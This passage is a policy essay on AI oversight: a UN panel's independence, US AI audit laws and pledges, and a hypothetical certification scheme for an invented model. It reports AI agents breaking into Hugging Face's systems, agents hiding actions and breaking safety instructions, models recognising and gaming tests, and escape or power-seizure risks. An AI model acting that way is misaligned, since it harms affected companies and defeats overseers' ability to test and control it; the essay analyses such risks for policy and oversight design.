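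The panel's publications about industry are its best answer to suspicions that industry controls it. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel released a brief on the incident on 21 September, and the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises the brief.

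The panel found that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked and that safeguards were not improving as fast as AI's capabilities. It was more concerned that current training methods can lead AI agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they are doing. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also did not take the uncertainty as evidence that AI would remain controllable.

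A panel controlled by OpenAI would hardly have written this brief. The brief also does not seem to favour Anthropic, because its criticism of training methods applies well beyond one company. But it is little evidence of whether the panel leans the other way. Loss of control is the danger Bengio is best known for warning about, so a panel that gave his views too much weight might have reached the same conclusions, though they could still be correct.

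Tucker and colleagues suspect a similar slant in the July report. They think it puts catastrophic risks ahead of the harms AI already causes, and that this reflects the research interests of some prominent members. The report's summary only partly supports their complaint, since it discusses child abuse images, deepfakes and deaths linked to chatbots before catastrophic risks. Their request that the panel explain how it ranked its topics is still reasonable, because the choice of topics can slant a report.

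The brief also illustrates the case for putting people with current expertise on the panel. It appeared within months of the incident, while an IPCC assessment takes six or seven years. In a field that changes this quickly, a slower panel would often describe systems that companies had already replaced. However, Oweke notes that briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports, and the panel released this one as an "advance unedited version".

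### What governments can still do

The panel is best protected at the publication stage. According to the United Nations, nobody at the UN reviews or approves the panel's findings, whereas governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line. That independence was controversial. Oweke recalls that developing countries wanted governments to have some say over how the panel was run, and that richer countries fiercely opposed this.

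Governments can still put pressure on the panel in other ways. In 2027, the Assembly will review the Global Digital Compact, the agreement that led to the panel, and may then decide whether the panel should continue. Members who want it to continue have a reason not to offend too many governments before then.

All 40 members' terms also end in February 2029. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) notes that Guterres is stepping down. His successor will presumably draw up the next list, which could replace the whole panel, much as Kennedy replaced the vaccine committee, but without dismissing anyone. If a third of the terms ended each year, a Secretary-General who wanted a different panel would need two years to replace a majority.

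The panel could also be captured through its secretariat. The Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies coordinates the secretariat, although Oweke says governments had not wanted to give that office the job. UN agencies compete for responsibilities and donations, and governments hoped to keep the panel out of those rivalries. The office, ITU and UNESCO all provide staff for the secretariat, and the same three bodies reviewed the applicants to the panel. The UN says the secretariat does not direct the scientific work, but its duties include "substantive support" when the panel asks for it. Tucker and colleagues want the secretariat to be clearly separated from the scientific work.

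The panel's rules on members' interests and on settling disagreements are much weaker than its protection against government editing. For now, these gaps can do less damage because the panel cannot regulate companies or prescribe policy. A party that captured it would gain influence over the debate but could not authorise the release of a product. The gaps would matter far more if a treaty or law made the panel's "broad consensus" the condition for lifting a ban. Before giving it that power, governments should at least require published declarations of interests and a stated voting rule.

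## Which safeguards fit AI safety certification

Safety certification means a formal finding by an assessor that an AI system meets a stated safety standard. If a law made a certifier's approval a condition of release, the certifier could authorise the release of an AI model, which the UN's panel cannot do. By late 2026, Illinois and California had passed laws on AI audits, six companies had signed a White House accord on outside checks, and Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to bring in independent evaluators. None of these arrangements requires a developer to obtain a finding of "safe" before it releases a model.

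### Who checks AI systems now

Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026 and became the first state to require third-party audits of AI developers, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a company that trains the largest models and has revenue above $500 million a year must hire an auditor every year from 2028. The company chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor may see all the materials it reasonably needs, but the company can require the auditor to read them on the premises and can restrict note-taking.

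The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law, which mainly means publishing a safety framework and keeping to it. The company writes that framework itself, so an auditor could find full compliance even if the framework is weak. Violations can cost $1 million the first time and $3 million after that, according to Carahsoft, which sells technology to governments. For any company large enough to need an audit, $1 million is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue.

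California passed two laws in September, but neither requires a developer to hire a verifier or auditor. The first, in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), directs a state agency to set criteria for approving "independent verification organizations". The company being assessed may pay these organizations, but the payment may not depend on the result. Under the second, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors must be registered to sell audits of compliance with state law starting in 2029. They must report any material gaps in their access, but only to the company they audited.

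Early drafts of SB 813 came much closer to certification. Private bodies would have certified models as safe, and the developer of a certified model would have had a defence if sued over harm the model caused. A later draft weakened this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care. Under the final law, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case. This makes the auditors less powerful, but also gives developers less reason to capture them.

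The White House accord of 29 September commits Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. Its terms, quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*, also require a committee of each company's board to receive the findings and see that managers fix any problems. The accord names no common auditor and no single method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements and that President Trump himself called it "morally binding".

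Anthropic has gone further than the accord asks. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, which will publish its risk assessments. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised the same kind of access, and on 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praised the choice of assessors but judged that the agreements fell short of Altman's promise (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026).

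| Scheme | Who chooses the assessor | Who pays | Access | Does the finding bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | The developer, but not by result | Whatever the audit reasonably needs, under the developer's security rules | It cannot block a release, but violations can bring fines |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | The client, from auditors the state has approved or registered | Usually the client, but not by result | No guaranteed access | No, though a court may consider it |
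| White House accord | The developer | Not settled | Not settled | No, the accord is voluntary |
| Embedded evaluators | The developer | Anthropic pays Accenture; some nonprofits may use their own money | Employee-like for METR at Anthropic; less at OpenAI, in Mowshowitz's view | No, the pledges are voluntary |

Under all of these schemes, the company can choose its own assessor, as Gujarat's factories did before the experiment there.

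### Why AI is hard to certify

Many of the people who best understand the largest models work for the companies that build them, and often hold shares in those companies. These companies also control most of the evidence. When METR investigated the Hugging Face attack, it used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI and a model from the same family as the attackers, according to California Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*. METR's findings may be sound, but the company under investigation supplied both the records and much of what METR used to analyse them.

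Test results also go out of date quickly. At the rate the UN panel cited, the length of software tasks that AI can complete would grow three- to eightfold between annual audits. Testing a finished model just before release may also be too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such a test could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. A company may also use a model internally for months before releasing it. Apollo's business is testing models, and it wants to work inside the laboratories, so it gains if developers accept this argument.

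Apollo also warns about evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Unlike a drug in a trial, a model that recognises a test might behave better because of it. A perfect score would then reveal little about how the model will behave in use.

Finally, wrongly certifying a dangerous model would do far more harm than wrongly delaying a safe one. If it would do 1,000 times as much, an assessor should certify only when the chance of danger is below about 0.1%. As with mammograms, experts have no special authority over that trade-off, so lawmakers should set the figure openly instead of leaving each assessor to assume one.

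### What each safeguard would need

**Excluding conflicted assessors** would need rules on business ties as well as shares. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. But it is paying Accenture to evaluate it, and the two companies already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators published an open letter against such arrangements. A firm that hopes to keep a client has a reason to be lenient, as Gujarat's old auditors did.

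The rules on auditors' future employment leave another gap. An early draft of AB 1405 barred auditors from working for a company within 12 months of auditing it, but the final law bars them from seeking or accepting a job there only during the audit. A strict exclusion rule would fail where only the developer's engineers understand how a model works, because the assessors would still have to hear from them.

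**Balanced panels and selection by lot** suit different parts of certification. SB 813 requires California's agency to consult working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies and AI safety experts. Balance is sensible here because rivals can spot a standard that favours one of them. A balanced panel would be less useful for deciding whether a model is safe, because two evenly matched camps would deadlock under any supermajority rule.

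Choosing auditors by lottery would suit individual verdicts better, and California's registers could supply the pool. The state would have to assign auditors to companies and pay them from a common fund, which neither law provides for. The lottery would fail if developers' allies filled the registers.

**Adversarial collaboration** needs critics and developers to agree on a test. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes something close to this, in which a developer states its safety claims and outside evaluators try to verify or falsify them. This gives both sides specific claims to argue about. However, a developer that writes all the claims can leave out claims about dangers, so critics should be able to add their own. Both sides would have to agree on the method in public, but the test questions would have to stay secret, because a developer could train its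 next model on questions it had seen.

**Competitive review** needs challengers who have as much access as the first team without relying on the developer's goodwill. Even contact with a company's staff can be contentious. OpenAI said it dismissed three employees in the autumn of 2026 for mishandling sensitive information. Two of them believe the reason was how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a CNBC report reprinted by Formosa Deportiva. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, other employees may now hesitate to talk to a challenger.

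**A registered evidence standard** would address a complaint from the industry group TechNet, which told Illinois legislators that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" (CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*). Published thresholds would leave less to the auditor's judgement. But they would need frequent revision as models changed, and whoever controlled the revisions could control the audit results.

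### Anthropic amends its own standard

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments. In earlier versions, Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

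The headline indicates that Anthropic did not want to slow down while its rivals kept going. A serious argument for this is that a pause by the most cautious company might only hand the lead to a less cautious one. Even *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty to halt the race, accepts that other developers would continue if only the cautious ones stopped.

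Competition was nothing new in 2026, and a rival's progress does not make a company's own safeguards better. Anthropic changed what it would do if its safeguards were inadequate, and that response matters as much as the definition of "adequate". A registered standard should therefore fix both the threshold and the consequence of failing to meet it.

Anthropic could make the change because the policy was its own. The Illinois law would still let a company do something similar. A developer may change its framework without anyone else's approval and has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. The FDA likewise explained its change of standard for aducanumab only after the decision had taken effect.

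### A hypothetical certification

The following design combines parts of the earlier cases with some additions to deal with their failures. None of the laws or pledges above contains it.

| Part of the design | Origin |
|---|---|
| A separate board publishes the thresholds and controls amendments | Inferred from aducanumab |
| Officials draw assessors by lot and pay them from a common fund | Tested on Gujarat's pollution auditors |
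| Company staff appear as witnesses but cannot vote | Adapted from the FDA's non-voting members |
| A challenger team, also drawn by lot, argues against the provisional verdict | Inferred from the failure of Team B |
| Dissenters may publish their reasons | NIH practice |

Suppose a developer wants to release Heron, an invented model that would run companies' computer systems without supervision. The law requires a certificate first, which the panel grants only if at least 12 of its 15 members vote "safe". Assessors are paid from a fund to which all large developers must contribute, so no developer is an assessor's client.

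The board published its standard before anyone tested Heron. It requires 95% confidence that the model breaks out of its access limits in fewer than 1 in 100,000 tasks. The simplest test would be about 300,000 tasks with no breach at all, but a model ten times as safe as required would fail that 26% of the time. The board therefore chose a test of 475,000 tasks that allows one breach. A model that breaks out exactly once in 100,000 tasks would average 4.75 breaches, so its chance of passing is

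e⁻⁴·⁷⁵ × (1 + 4.75) ≈ 5%.

A model ten times as safe would pass 92% of the time. The longer test passes safe models much more often without passing dangerous ones more often. To account for evaluation awareness, the standard excludes from the 475,000 any task that Heron appears to have recognised as a test, but still counts any breach during that task.

Heron completes 475,000 tasks with one breach. The developer's engineers explain how they trained it, answer questions and leave the room. In a provisional vote, 13 panel members call it safe, so the challengers must argue that it is not. If the panel had leaned the other way, they would have argued for the model. Because the vote decides which side the challengers argue, nobody has to guess in advance which way the experts are likely to be wrong, whereas the sponsors of Team B had to.

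The challengers search Heron's records and find signs that it recognised 40% of the tasks as tests. Excluding those leaves one breach in 285,000 tasks, which is only enough to claim that Heron commits a breach in fewer than about 1 in 60,000 tasks. Under the published rule, the fund's technicians must run more tasks until another 190,000 count. Heron completes them without a second breach.

The final vote is again 13 to 2 for "safe". The two dissenters write that a model could recognise a test without leaving any sign of it in its records. They may be right, and the board learns from their statement what to work on next. The certificate covers this version of Heron, for this use, for six months.

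Any later amendment applies only to untested models, and the board can suspend a certificate only if it publishes evidence of a new danger and sets an end date.

### Attacking it as a developer

A developer that wanted a "safe" verdict regardless of the evidence would probably try to influence the board first, long before anyone drew a panel. It could propose a threshold for the kinds of task on which its models already behave well and offer to supply the tests. To guard against this, the rules could require the board to show how its standard would have judged models that later caused trouble, including those in the Hugging Face attack.

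The developer might then try to get its allies into the pool. It could give research grants to academics who met the entry requirements, or let promising candidates know that it was hiring. An exclusion rule can bar people who currently hold the developer's grants. Barring assessors from working for a company for two years after judging its model would deal with some of the job offers, though it might also discourage good people from serving.

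A developer may find it easier to control the evidence than the people who assess it. It could submit a well-behaved version of Heron and release another. A digital fingerprint of the model's files would expose a direct swap, and the technicians could repeat some tests after release. An internal record that the developer has never mentioned is much harder to discover. Employee-like access helps because assessors can ask staff what records exist. Staff have to feel safe answering, so the design would need legal protection for those who talk to assessors.

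Developers could also use security rules to slow the assessors down. Illinois lets developers restrict assessors' note-taking and decide what to black out in the published report. The fund should make both decisions instead, after hearing the developer's objections.

A developer whose model fails the test could keep resubmitting it. A model that breaks out exactly as often as the threshold allows has a 5% chance of passing the test once, but a 23% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. The board should publish every attempt and refuse another until the developer has made a substantial change to the model.

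These defences make it harder to get an unsafe system certified as safe, but they depend on the board writing a demanding standard and enforcing it. A government that favoured the developer could appoint a weaker board. Staggered terms would slow this but not prevent it.

### Attacking it as an opponent

Someone who wanted to prevent a verdict would also start with the standard, perhaps by demanding that Heron never break out in any number of tasks. This demand would be easy to expose because the board must publish the chance that a safe model would pass, which would be zero. A subtler opponent would ask for new tests each time Heron passed the old ones. The amendment rule prevents this unless the board is willing to suspend certificates repeatedly. A court should be able to end a repeated suspension that rests on no new evidence.

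Opponents do best to target the vote, because any four members can block a certificate. The next table shows how the outcome depends on the share of the pool that an interested party controls. On the left, opponents try to block a model that each honest member has a 90% chance of calling safe. On the right, a developer tries to win certification for a model that each honest member has only a 50% chance of calling safe. The second figure in each pair allows one rehearing by a newly drawn panel if the first panel does not certify the model.

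| Captured share of the pool | Widely trusted model certified despite opponents (one hearing / two) | Disputed model certified with the developer's help (one hearing / two) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94% / 99.7% | 2% / 3% |
| 10% | 69% / 90% | 4% / 8% |
| 30% | 14% / 25% | 17% / 32% |

When 10% of members are captured, a rehearing is worthwhile because it leads to the approval of many trusted models that the first panel rejected and rarely to the approval of a disputed one. At 30%, a rehearing helps disputed models more than trusted ones. The design should therefore allow one rehearing only if the entry rules keep the captured share low, though officials can never measure that share exactly. The figures assume that honest members vote independently. In practice they would all see the same evidence, so the second panel would often agree with the first.

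Dissenters should have to state their reasons and say what evidence would change their minds, so that the public can judge whether they are stalling. A "no" vote should count even if it does not cite a published threshold. Discounting such votes would weaken the blocking members, but whoever discounted the votes would then control the verdict.

An opponent could also stop the panel from sitting by suing over its membership or persuading legislators to freeze the fund. The American vaccine committee's long suspension shows how effective this can be. Letting Heron go on sale once a deadline passed would not solve the problem, because it would give the developer an incentive to stall. Keeping last year's pool and levy in force until someone lawfully replaces them would at least ensure there was always a panel to draw.

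### Are there enough assessors?

The pool of potential assessors may be very small. Tom's Guide quotes a documentary's estimate that fewer than 200 people focus specifically on AI safety, compared with more than 20,000 trying to build human-level AI. If each certification took fifteen assessors three months, it would require 3.75 person-years, so ten certifications a year would take about a fifth of the working time of 200 people. Excluding people with conflicts of interest and drawing challengers from the same pool would leave even fewer assessors.

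It is also uncertain how many people are needed to examine a developer properly. METR's team at Anthropic has six members. Jacob Krell, a security specialist quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, said "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents.

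To reduce the panel's workload, permanent technicians paid from the fund could run the tests, and the assessors could judge the results. Some seats could go to statisticians and computer-security experts who have never worked on AI safety, though they would need time to learn the subject. The technicians would also become another target for capture, much like the UN panel's secretariat. For the first few years, it would be more realistic to certify only a handful of the most powerful models.

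### Secrecy and delay

Publishing everything would be dangerous. For example, a dissenter who thought Heron could help someone make a weapon could not safely publish the instructions. Anthropic points out that some of the information behind its safety work could help malicious actors, and that some is commercially sensitive.

The public could still see the thresholds, the number of tests and breaches, the vote, and a list of anything the assessors requested but did not get. That list would extend an existing California requirement that auditors report gaps in access to the company. Officials with security clearance could read the rest. Outsiders would have to trust these officials on some points, as they do with other secret evidence, but would know which points.

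Delay also has drawbacks. The draft treaty's proponents concede that a halt would sacrifice beneficial uses of AI and impose costs on industry. Whether a shorter delay is worthwhile depends on how much damage the model could do at worst. Suppose that certification takes four months and that each month without Heron costs society $1 billion. If a wrongly certified Heron could cause $10 trillion of damage, certification is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of that mistake by more than 0.04 percentage points. If the worst case were $10 billion, it would have to reduce the chance by more than 40 points, which is far less plausible. Compulsory certification therefore makes sense for models that could cause a catastrophe, but not for most others.

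A law that applied to every developer would also weaken Anthropic's reason for dropping its pledge, because its domestic rivals would have to wait too, though foreign ones might not. According to an estimate in the draft treaty, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months if the United States paused alone. Certification would delay releases without stopping research, so it should reduce the American lead less than a pause would, but a slow process that also covered internal use could still erase much of it.

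### When nobody knows how to test

The most fundamental objection is that a fair procedure cannot make up for missing science. According to the draft treaty, nobody knows how to align advanced AI with human values, "including regulators or an international standards body". If that is right, 15 honest assessors with full access could still certify a lethal system. They might all share a mistaken assumption, as the American intelligence agencies did about Soviet missiles in 1964.

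The objection is much stronger for some claims than for others. Testers can count how often Heron breaks out of its access limits during ordinary tasks, but no threshold for that rate would show whether a superintelligence would seize power when it had a real opportunity. Testers cannot run 475,000 trials to find out, and a model capable of seizing power might recognise every trial as a test.

The panel should therefore vote first on whether a valid test exists for each danger the standard covers. Where it finds none, it should return "insufficient evidence" instead of treating a clean result on an easier test as reassurance. The law would then have to say whether the developer may proceed. Under the *Statement on Superintelligence*, the developer could not. Opponents would call that rule a permanent ban, and it might prove to be one if nobody finds a way to show that the technology is safe.
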